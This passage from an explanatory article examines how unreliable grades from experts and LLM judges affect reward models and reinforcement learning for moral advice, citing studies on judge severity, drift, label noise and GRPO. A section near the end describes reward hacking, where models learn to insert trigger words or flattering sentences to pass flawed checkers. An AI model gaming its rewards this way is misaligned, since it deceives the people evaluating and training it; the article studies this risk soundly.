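Pluralism doesn't justify every disagreement, however, because an expert may misread the answer, overlook the gas or be wrong about how dementia affects a person's capacity to decide. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that ratings can differ because people hold different values, have no real opinion but answer anyway, or understand a criterion differently. A developer should preserve differences in values, discard or discount ratings that reflect no real opinion, and rewrite ambiguous criteria.

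Regrading helps to find ratings that don't reflect a stable judgment. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. But regrading can't reveal that two experts understand "good reasoning" differently, since each may apply their own definition consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the least consistent raters from another dataset changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, and that the more consistent raters saw more harm. A person who rates everything 100 would be consistent, so the link between consistency and seeing more harm may partly reflect ratings crowded near the top of the scale.

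### Whether anyone is a moral expert

A developer needs some way to know who is right before calling one expert mistaken. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad thought that moral philosophers had no information about right and wrong that the public lacked. The philosopher Peter Singer replied in 1972 that moral philosophers still have advantages, because they know how to avoid errors in argument, understand moral concepts and can think full time about moral problems.

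Sarah McGrath argues that we can't check a supposed moral expert without relying on our own moral judgments, whereas we can check a weather forecaster against the weather. Philosophers also disagree too much for the profession's views to serve as a check. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 37% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards theories based on duties and 31% towards theories based on consequences. They can't all have the correct theory, and we can't tell from their training which of them do.

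Julia Driver distinguishes expertise in moral judgment, in moral practice and in moral analysis. This makes the problem more manageable, because philosophers who waver over the trolley problem may still be good at evaluating arguments. The case for paying experts is therefore fairly strong when they grade analysis and much weaker when they grade verdicts. But grading analysis still involves moral judgment, because graders have to decide which objections are too important to leave out.

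### One component with two meanings

Stable disagreement about particular answers, the grader-by-answer component, is noise on one view and information on the other. Suppose again that half of Kishore's residual variation, or 0.196, is stable taste. One grader's reliability would then be 0.69 if the developer treats that taste as error, or 0.85 if the developer thinks each expert's considered view is worth measuring.

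No number of extra grades can show which developer is right. Each grader's stable reaction to an answer could be the sum of a legitimate difference in values and a mistake:

ν(ag) = legitimate difference(ag) + mistake(ag)

More grades would make the estimate of the total, 0.196, more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of it comes from values and how much from mistakes.

The philosopher gave Answer B a 2 and the ethicist gave it a 4, for an average of 3. If the gap is error, a developer should average the scores, and a larger panel would be better still. If the gap reflects a reasonable disagreement about promises, averaging makes Answer B look the same as a dull answer that both experts gave a 3.

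The scores alone can't show why the experts disagree, so the developer could show each expert the other's explanation and ask them to grade again. If the ethicist had missed that the father asked for the promise with exactly this decline in mind, and now raises Answer A's score, an oversight probably caused part of the gap. If both experts understand each other's arguments and keep their scores, a difference in values becomes more likely. But an expert can also keep a mistaken score out of stubbornness, or abandon a correct one because a colleague seems confident.

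## How well language models grade in place of experts

A chatbot in training can produce tens of thousands of answers, far more than experts can discuss. Developers therefore often use experts' work to guide an LLM judge, which then grades the answers. The judge can repeat the experts' mistakes and also make new ones.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) shows why researchers use a model instead of experts to grade during training. The researchers trained a language model to write research plans, and a copy of the original model graded each plan on ten criteria. The main run lasted 100 steps. If each step covered 64 research goals with eight plans each, the copy graded 51,200 plans. Experts needed about 45 minutes to compare two plans, so one expert would have needed 19,200 hours to compare them all in pairs, or more than nine years of full-time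 work. The researchers used experts only for a final check of 100 pairs, which took 225 hours.

A language model judge applies whatever is in its rubric, including the philosopher's weights, to thousands of answers the philosopher never sees. It also has biases that don't come from the experts. Goel and colleagues capped their plans at 750 words because of one such bias, toward long answers. Averaging several experts' grades partly cancels their errors, but a single judge's errors affect every reward in the same way.

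### Copilot and essays about ethical decisions

The evidence closest to moral advice comes from a study in which Liu and colleagues had Copilot grade 100 student essays on ethical decisions. Copilot matched the human raters better on some criteria than on others, and it tended to give too much credit to emotionally salient stories. A model judge with the same tendency might over-reward an answer that dwells on the father's fear of care homes, even if the answer doesn't explain why one duty outweighs another.

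Copilot's severity was within the human range, a fairly weak standard because a judge as harsh as the harshest rater would meet it. Raters of such essays can differ enough to matter, and Holzman (2018), in *Evaluating rater effects in the context of ethical reasoning essay assessment*, discusses adjusting students' scores for these differences. A judge could also have average severity overall but grade sad stories generously and dry ones harshly.

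The judge's instructions also affect how well it grades. In *Aligning AI and Human Judgment*, Wang, Hathcoat and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of prompting Copilot to grade 100 essays from the same university. The rubric's five criteria are identifying the ethical issue, choosing relevant questions from the university's list of eight, explaining why they apply, analysing them, and weighing them against one another. Copilot was least consistent when it had only the rubric and scoring instructions. Adding example essays reduced its errors, but its scores then depended on which examples the researchers chose. It came closest to the human raters when it had to give a score, check its reasoning against the rubric and revise.

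On some criteria, agreement then approached the level found between human raters, which suggests it fell short on others. The article gives no agreement figures. The researchers picked the best of the four methods using the same 100 essays, so that method might do slightly worse on new essays.

### Why correlation can't show severity

Developers often choose a language model as a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how much this measure can miss. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, then had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays. Of the essays, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, and the other 1,400 were in English. Each model normally graded each essay three times.

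On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge's average score was 219 points above the harshest judge's, but every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. The table shows five of the 12 judges.

| Judge | Average score compared with human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
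| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, although their average scores are 149 points apart. The judge with the highest correlation was also one of the harshest. This is possible because correlation depends only on how far each score lies from its own judge's average. If J is the judge's score, H is the human score and c is any constant:

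corr(J + c, H) = cov(J + c, H) / [σ(J + c)σ(H)] = cov(J, H) / [σ(J)σ(H)] = corr(J, H)

Taking 200 points off every essay would not change the correlation. As with human graders, a constant difference in scores matters if there is a pass mark or if different judges grade different answers.

Trained people can agree much more closely than the models did on how severely to grade. Two human raters had graded each English essay, and their average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale on any of the four essay tasks. The gap between the most lenient and the harshest of the 11 model judges on those tasks was 15% to 33%. This exaggerates the contrast, because it compares the extremes of 11 judges with the gap between two people, but on a fairer measure the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

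The correlations of around 0.5 are partly due to the human scores, which came from websites that mark practice essays and don't identify the graders. On the English essays, the best judge on each task correlated with one human rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two human raters correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.

None of these essays tested ethical reasoning, so the 219 points can't be applied to moral advice. The judges' severity also differed between the Brazilian and English essays, so a developer would have to measure it again on moral answers.

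### Stable scores that are still wrong

Asking a judge to grade the same answer several times and averaging the scores seems an obvious way to improve them. In Sunkavalli's study, one call was enough for nine of the 12 judges to reach a self-consistency of 0.80, and two were enough for the rest. But the scores were not much more accurate, because repeated calls reduce only the random part of the error. For k calls:

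average squared error = offset² + lasting disagreement² + random variance / k

The offset is the judge's average difference from the human scores. Lasting disagreement is how much the judge's and human scores for a particular essay typically still differ after the offset is removed and the random part is averaged out. It includes any errors in the human scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an offset of 189 points and a typical error of 243 points with three calls. If its random variance equaled the 12 judges' average of 1,877, its error would be about 246 points with one call and 242 with unlimited calls. Removing the offset would reduce the three-call error to about 153 points.

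Using different judges helps more than calling one judge repeatedly. The variance components for the Brazilian essays give one score from one judge a dependability of 0.60, if differences between essay topics are counted as real. Unlimited calls to that judge would raise it only to 0.65, while one call to each of four judges would raise it to 0.86. However, dependability measures how well the average would generalize to other judges, not how close it would be to human scores. All 11 judges were harsher than the human raters on all four English tasks, so their average would be stable but too low. Averaging would also not remove a shared preference for long answers, like the one in Kishore's simulated example.

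### What a few human grades can correct

A developer can estimate a judge's offset by having people grade a small set of anchor answers, then add the average difference to the judge's other scores. In an exploratory part of the study, Sunkavalli tested this on Brazilian essays that were not among the anchors.

| Human-graded anchor essays | Typical error across the judges, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
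| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten essays. Suppose the typical error would be d if the developer knew the offset exactly. Estimating the offset from n anchors adds a little more error:

typical error = d × √(1 + 1/n)

With d at 159.5, this formula gives 167, 162 and 160, which match the measured results. Even with unlimited anchors, the error would stay at about 160 points, because a single correction can't fix disagreements about particular essays. Also stretching or compressing the judge's scale reduced the error to 154 points with 100 anchors.

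Correction makes a large difference when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged against the human scores, and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which reduced its total error rate from 57% to 26%.

A single offset may also be wrong for part of the scale. The judges were harsher on better essays in two of the four English tasks, showed no such pattern in a third, and showed the reverse in the fourth. If a judge of moral advice is harshest on the best answers, anchors of average quality won't reveal it.

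The developer also has to decide who grades the anchors. If only the philosopher does, the correction will bring the judge's severity closer to the philosopher's. Having several experts grade each anchor would help, and is feasible for 30 answers but not for 51,200.

Correcting the total score doesn't remove halo. When judges and trained people scored the same English essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli's first comparison had suggested that judges might show more, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved halo among the six cheapest judges. A developer could do the same for moral advice, so that concern about the gas is less likely to lower Answer A's score for clarity.

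### When a new version changes the grades

Human graders can drift over weeks, but an update to a judge can change every later score at once. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
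| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes go in both directions, even between successive versions of Claude Sonnet, so a developer can't predict the next change from the last. The drop of 133 points is 13% of the scale, equivalent to about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. In the earlier example, a smaller drift of 0.3 points made a harmless chatbot update look damaging.

Grading the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of a model would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, would take about 100 essays. Checking agreement with human scores can also reveal an update, but it's less sensitive and doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient. The old version isn't always available for comparison. For example, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study.

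### Less agreement on matters of judgment

Judges that are equally severe can still disagree about what counts as a good reason. In Goel and colleagues' study, three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) took each criterion and checked the relevant part of a research plan for seven kinds of fault. The table shows how much pairs of judges agreed on four of these faults, and on whether the plan met the criterion overall.

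| Question for the judges | Kappa between judges |
|---|---|
| Does the plan do everything the criterion asks? | about 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Is the rationale well justified? | below 0.35 |
| Is it free of overlooked flaws? | below 0.35 |
| Is it free of ethical problems? | below 0.25 |
| Does it meet the criterion overall? | 0.37 to 0.42 |

Judges agreed on ethical problems more than 90% of the time, but nearly every plan passed, which lowers kappa as it did in the philosopher and ethicist's second table. The low kappa therefore doesn't show that judges find ethics especially hard. The low figures for rationale and flaws are more worrying, because moral reasoning depends on both. Judges would probably agree that Answer B asks what the father wants, but they might disagree about whether one sentence is enough to justify setting the promise aside.

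Student work shows a similar pattern. AACSB, which accredits business schools, reports in *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026) that AI scores agreed with human scores about as well as human raters agreed with each other, or better, in all five disciplines studied. Agreement was weaker on the criterion that covers assumptions, biases, other perspectives and ethical considerations. The best judge may also depend on the criterion. None of the systems compared in *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026) was closest to human scores on every trait of argumentative essays. These results are a reason to check LLM judges, including the one that applies MoReBench's rubrics, separately on each kind of criterion.

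The judges of research plans were also much stricter than experts. When most of the experts thought a plan met a criterion, each judge agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. Part of the gap arose because experts generally accepted a plan that addressed the criterion imperfectly, while judges had to fail it if they found any of the seven faults.

Choosing the better of two plans avoids that problem, but the judges still varied in how often they agreed with the experts. GPT-5 matched the experts' majority choice 75% of the time (kappa 0.44), and Claude Sonnet 4 matched it 50% of the time (kappa 0.08). A majority vote of the three judges matched it 69% of the time, so combining judges didn't clearly improve on the best single judge. With about 100 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of around ten points.

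### How the scoring method changes the result

A judge's scores also depend on whether it has a detailed rubric. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four models grade AI-written treatment advice for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. Each judge scored the same advice out of 100 with and without a rubric written for that patient. The rubrics lowered each judge's average score by between 22 and 46 points.

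With the rubric, average scores for the seven questions ranged from 27 to 66, compared with 74 to 78 without it. Scores dropped least on whether the advice took account of the patient's other illnesses, and most on whether it met South Korea's rules for insurance cover. This would make sense if a rubric helps most when the judge hasn't learned the standard.

The rubric also reversed the order of two models, with judges giving higher average scores to advice from Gemma 4 than from Qwen 3.5 only when they didn't use it. It widened the score gap between advice written with and without reference documents by a factor of 1.8 to 5.1. Baek and colleagues take this as a sign that rubrics help judges recognise quality. But the documents covered much of what was in the rubric's criteria, so some of the gap may come from that overlap. No clinicians graded the advice, so the study can't show which set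 of scores was closer to expert opinion.

The scoring format changed along with the rubric. With the rubric, judges scored separate elements from 0 to 2, which the researchers added up, while without it they gave one score out of 100. Using the same format for both would test the rubric's content more fairly. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* has a similar limitation. GPT-4o graded school students' evaluations of scientific evidence with a kappa of 0.73 to 0.75 when it had a rubric and examples. Kappa fell to −0.05 when the researchers removed the context from the prompts, but they also removed human oversight.

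### Choosing which answers experts should check

A developer might have several LLM judges grade every answer and send experts only the ones the judges disagree on. This would save a lot of expert time if models and people found the same answers hard to grade.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared human ratings of 1,600 news summaries with ratings from 17 small open models. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model and treated a summary as hard to grade on a criterion if its ratings were far from the Rasch model's predictions. Human and LLM estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37 for quality but only 0.09 for difficulty. With only the expert raters and the larger models, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for difficulty.

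If the same is true of moral advice, judges could agree on many answers that the philosopher and the ethicist would disagree about. Experts would therefore need to check a random sample of the answers the judges agree on, as well as the disputed ones.

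## What unreliable grades do to reward models and reinforcement learning

Training treats every grade as correct, whether it comes from an expert or an LLM judge. Some grading errors cancel out over thousands of answers, but others teach the model the wrong thing.

### Ratings from a real training project

The news summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed came from an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise text. People compared pairs of summaries, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices, then used reinforcement learning to produce models that scored well on it. The raters scored the finished models' summaries, along with some written by people, to compare the models.

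At least two raters scored 371 of these summaries. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for coverage and 0.47 for overall quality, about as low as for factual accuracy. It was only 0.31 for coherence, partly because raters gave many top scores.

The model with the highest raw average score had learned from example summaries. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish corrected for rater severity and centrality, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both that model and the human-written summaries. The raters who scored one of these two models had been unusually harsh. A developer who looked only at raw averages could have concluded that human feedback worked less well than it did.

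The new ranking is tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each system because they could not estimate a joint model, so the corrected scores may not share a common scale. The ratings were also collected after training and never used as rewards, so they show how large grading error can be in a real project but not how that error affects training.

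### What a reward model learns from noisy labels

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, then:

probability that a grader prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the graders' choices. Suppose graders would choose A 90% of the time if they made no recording errors, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.20. If they record the wrong choice in a random 20% of comparisons, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and the difference shrinks to 1.05. With enough comparisons of similar answers, such random errors shrink the differences between rewards but don't reverse the ranking.

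Errors that graders share, such as a preference for long answers, don't shrink this way. The reward model learns them, and more comparisons only make it estimate them more precisely.

A reward model also can't distinguish random slips from a difference in values. Suppose three-quarters of the panel are philosophers who prefer Answer A, which keeps the woman's father at home, and the rest are ethicists who prefer Answer B. The reward difference is then log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. It would be the same if every expert thought A was better but a quarter of their choices were slips. Hiring three ethicists for every philosopher would reverse the sign, and the model would score B higher.

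Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the split. Developers usually add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β at 0.1 and even original odds, the chatbot would give Answer A about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times as often as Answer B. It would almost never recommend the care home, even though a quarter of the panel preferred that answer.

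Asking graders how strongly they prefer an answer provides more information but also adds a new source of error. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate thresholds that separate "slightly better" from "much better", much as a Rasch model does for scores. But they use the same thresholds for every grader, so someone who calls every small difference "much better" would still distort the rewards.

Averaging also fails when a reward model memorises individual labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the expected training loss for an answer x into two parts:

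loss = (1 − e(x)) × loss against the true label + e(x) × loss against wrong labels

Here e(x) is the chance that the label for x is wrong. Lowering the total loss means fitting some of the wrong labels, especially where e(x) is high. For moral advice, e(x) is likely to be high in the difficult cases.

Pan and colleagues used software to flag improbable labels in five public preference datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, depending on the dataset. An error rate near 50% would mean the labels were little better than random, but these figures are rough because the software can flag honest disagreement as well as mistakes.

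### How group-relative policy optimization uses a grade

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method of reinforcement learning for language models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward becomes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the chatbot writes eight answers to the woman's question and a grader passes two of them. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two passing answers each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have an advantage of −0.58.

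Subtracting the average removes the effect of a grader's severity, but only if the same grader scores the whole group. Suppose the eight answers are equally good, and the philosopher gives four of them a 3 while the more lenient ethicist gives the other four a 4. The advantages are −1 and +1, so training reinforces the four answers the ethicist happened to grade.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. If the ethicist had scored those answers only 0.1 points higher, the advantages would still be −1 and +1. When a chatbot's answers are all about equally good, small grading errors can therefore affect training as much as large differences in quality. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division.

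### Why the direction of training depends on Youden's J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random grading errors do under GRPO. They assume that every answer is either good or bad and that the chance of an error depends only on which it is. Let g be the share of good answers that pass, f the share of bad answers that pass, and b the share of the model's answers that are bad. Youden's index is J = g − f. The average reward is:

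m = (1 − b)g + bf = g − bJ

If s is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are:

good answers: (g − m)/s = bJ/s

bad answers: (f − m)/s = −(1 − b)J/s

The gap between them is J/s. Since s is positive, the sign of J decides which way training goes. If J is positive, good answers become more common. If J is zero, the grades carry no information and the model drifts. If J is negative, training makes the model worse. The speed follows from the same gap, with η as the learning rate:

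rate of change of b = −η × (J/s) × [b(1 − b)]²

The squared term makes training slow when almost all answers in a group are good or almost all are bad, because there is then little contrast to learn from.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model to write Python programs and reversing some of the automatic check results. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. The table shows how many it solved after 1,410 training steps.

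| J | Bad programs passed | Good programs failed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the sign of J. At the same J, passing bad programs did more damage than failing good ones, which suggests that a lenient grader may be riskier than a harsh one.

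Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J mostly changes the speed of training, not where it ends up. Their experiment doesn't establish that the endpoint is unaffected, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped. Their analysis also shows that the endpoint depends on J when training includes a KL penalty, since a weak signal does less to overcome the penalty. Noisy grades are therefore likely to produce a worse model when a developer has a limited budget or uses a KL penalty.

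### From agreement between graders to J

To calculate J directly, a developer would need to know which answers are good, and nobody has a list of good answers for moral advice. But a developer can measure how much graders agree and, under some strong assumptions, calculate J from that.

Suppose that half of the answers are good and that two graders each misjudge a share e of the good answers and the same share of the bad ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent. Then J = (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. The graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

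agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = (1 + J²)/2

Each grader passes half of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5, and:

kappa = [(1 + J²)/2 − 1/2] / (1/2) = J²

J is therefore the square root of kappa, just as the square root of reliability limits how closely a model can match noisy grades. The last two columns of the table below show how many training steps it would take to reduce bad answers from 50% to 10% or to 1%, as a multiple of the number needed with a perfect grader. They come from solving Rad and colleagues' equation without a KL penalty.

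| Kappa | J | Answers each grader misjudges | Steps to reach 10% bad | Steps to reach 1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 7% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.35 | 0.59 | 20% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 25% | 2.4 | 4.9 |

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. Their estimate is close for early improvement but too optimistic for removing the last few bad answers, because when almost every answer is good, most failing grades are mistakes.

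MoReBench's experts had a kappa of 0.75, which converts to a J of 0.87. The LLM judges who checked the rationale of research plans had a kappa below 0.35, which converts to a J below 0.59. A J of 0.87 or even 0.59 would be good enough to train on, but MoReBench's kappa is for single criteria, not whole answers, and the conversion depends on the share of answers that are good. If 90% were good, graders with a J of 0.87 would have a kappa of only 0.52.

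More seriously, squaring J removes its sign. Two graders who each misjudge 20% of answers have the same kappa as two who each misjudge 80%, because both pairs agree equally often.

Shared errors break the link altogether. Suppose the philosopher and the ethicist both dislike care homes so much that they pass every answer that keeps the father at home and fail every other answer. Their kappa is 1. If 50 of 100 answers are well reasoned, J depends on which answers happen to recommend keeping him at home:

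| Well-reasoned answers that keep him at home | Badly reasoned answers that keep him at home | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 1 | −0.2 |

In the last row, the experts agree perfectly and the chatbot's reasoning gets worse. Less extreme cases follow the same pattern. If c is the covariance between the two graders' errors, and each grader passes half of the answers, then:

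kappa = J² + 4c

When graders share some of their errors, c is positive and J is closer to zero than the square root of kappa. A kappa of 0.75 therefore means that J is at most 0.87.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate a fair amount of noise in the rewards. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write short Python programs, which automatic tests then checked. For each group of answers, they reversed all the test results with a set probability. At error rates up to 20%, the average score on 90 other problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0 that the model reached with correct rewards. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and much larger at 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval at 20% noise that runs from a loss of 2.9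 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group is also a mild kind of error. It turns each advantage A into −A, so if the reversal happens with probability p, the average is:

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

This points in the right direction whenever p is below 0.5. An expert's slips are more likely to affect one answer at a time, which changes how the answers in a group compare with one another. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for individual answers at a rate of 10%, the final score was 2.1 points lower than with correct rewards. Reversing individual test results lowered it by 3.2 points. They ran each setting only twice, but the figures suggest that experts' slips could do more harm than the 20% result implies.

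Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They rechecked the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct answers, and about the same as when the reward checked only that the answer was in the required format.

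Their second experiment used mistakes that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. After correcting the errors by hand, they trained five models on each version. Training on the uncorrected version gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy.

| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
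| Tasks | Python programs | Mathematics and database queries |
| Type of error | Reversed test results, redrawn each time | Wrong reference answers, the same each time |
| Share of rewards or references affected | 5% to 50% | 10% to 100% (mathematics), 62% (databases) |
| Main result | Loss within 1 point up to 20% noise | Losses of 8.5 to 10 points (mathematics, all wrong) and 5.7% to 12.1% (databases) |

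The amount of error explains some of the apparent conflict. When only 10% of the reference answers were wrong, Zhu and Kang's model lost 1.5 points, which is within the range of uncertainty in Plesner and colleagues' results.

The effect of grading errors depends mainly on whether they persist. Suppose a model meets the same question ten times during training, and each time there is a 20% chance that the reward is reversed. There is a 97% chance that the reward will be right at least six times, so the errors mostly cancel. If 20% of the questions instead have a wrong reference answer, those questions reward the wrong answer every time, however long training lasts.

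Zhu and Kang's wrong answers were also easy to learn, because they came from the same model that was being trained. The model's average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers, since it was rewarded for mistakes it already tended to make. A similar feedback loop could form if experts approved of arguments a chatbot already tended to make.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) resolve the conflict in much the same way in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. They conclude that random errors mostly slow training, while the effect of other errors depends more on their structure than on their frequency. In one study they cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If errors were random and symmetric, 81% accuracy would mean a J of 0.62, and the model should have improved.

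### Which kind of error experts make

Experts make both random and systematic errors. If a tired ethicist marks one answer too low, the next will probably get a fair grade, so the error resembles the noise in Plesner and colleagues' work. A philosopher who always gives promises more weight than safety will apply that preference to each new answer.

Rubrics make errors more likely to persist, because a developer usually writes one per question and uses it throughout training. If the rubric for the woman's question doesn't mention the gas, no answer loses credit for ignoring it, even after thousands of attempts. Expert bias is therefore closer to the errors Zhu and Kang studied. The damage might be smaller, though, because a rubric missing one criterion is still mostly right, while their reference answers were entirely wrong.

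Persistent errors don't always do harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied errors that were already in the tests for a set of Python problems and let some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward but did not change accuracy on other problems, and that the errors did not become more common during training.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

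A persistent grading error becomes dangerous when the model can trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker designed to make errors. In some runs, the checker passed any answer that contained a particular word.

When the error involved the word "Certainly", the model learned to open its answers with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without errors. When the error involved the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Randomly rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning.

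The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes, because J changed as the model learned. Suppose experts pass every good answer, along with any bad answer that says "I can hear how much you love your father". If 2% of bad answers contain that sentence at first, a developer who measures J before training will get 0.98, which is almost perfect. If the chatbot then learns to put the sentence in every answer, every bad answer passes and J falls to zero.

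Something similar can happen with rubrics, and a more accurate judge can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical rubrics in which a weak LLM judge credited the model with meeting more and more criteria as training continued. The share of this new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but other judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts.

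### Training on moral reasoning

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers software can check. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a model, of which most used mathematics and 44 used a Qwen model. Zhu and Kang say that open-ended tasks remain to be tested. A few experiments in 2026 trained models on moral reasoning, but none varied the amount of error in the grades.

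In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used MoReBench's rubrics as rewards. GPT-5 was too expensive to use as the judge, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate it. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the main set of dilemmas and 69% on the set organised by moral theory. If GPT-5's verdicts were correct and the small judge's errors were symmetric, its J would be 0.74 on the main set and 0.38 on the theory set. Training with these rewards raised one model's score from 0.37 to 0.67 on the main set and from 0.45 to 0.76 on the theory set.

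Those gains fit the prediction that any positive J is enough for progress, but they are gains in rubric scores and aren't evidence of better reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also found that highly rewarded answers to moral dilemmas were more alike than highly rewarded answers to mathematics problems. They suggest that training for moral reasoning may not need special methods to preserve variety. But the answers may be alike because the rubrics reward one style. Rad and colleagues' analysis is another reason for caution. Under GRPO, even with perfect grades, whichever good answer is most common at the start tends to crowd out the others. If experts judged Answers A and B equally good, the chatbot could still end up giving only one of them.

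*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score a model's moral reasoning from 0 to 4 as the model played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The researchers had not checked the judge's scores against human moral judgments, so even the sign of J is unknown.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, checked their judge against human ratings. They trained a small Google model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of one moral theory and compared them in pairs, and its verdicts served as the training rewards. On 15,000 other pairs of arguments that people had rated, the model gave the same verdict in both presentation orders about two-thirds of the time. Those consistent verdicts matched people's preferences in 78.5% of cases. A larger version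 of the model agreed with three experts about as closely as they agreed with each other, but it did not supply the rewards.

Training made the model more decisive without improving its moral judgment:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the order of the options is reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
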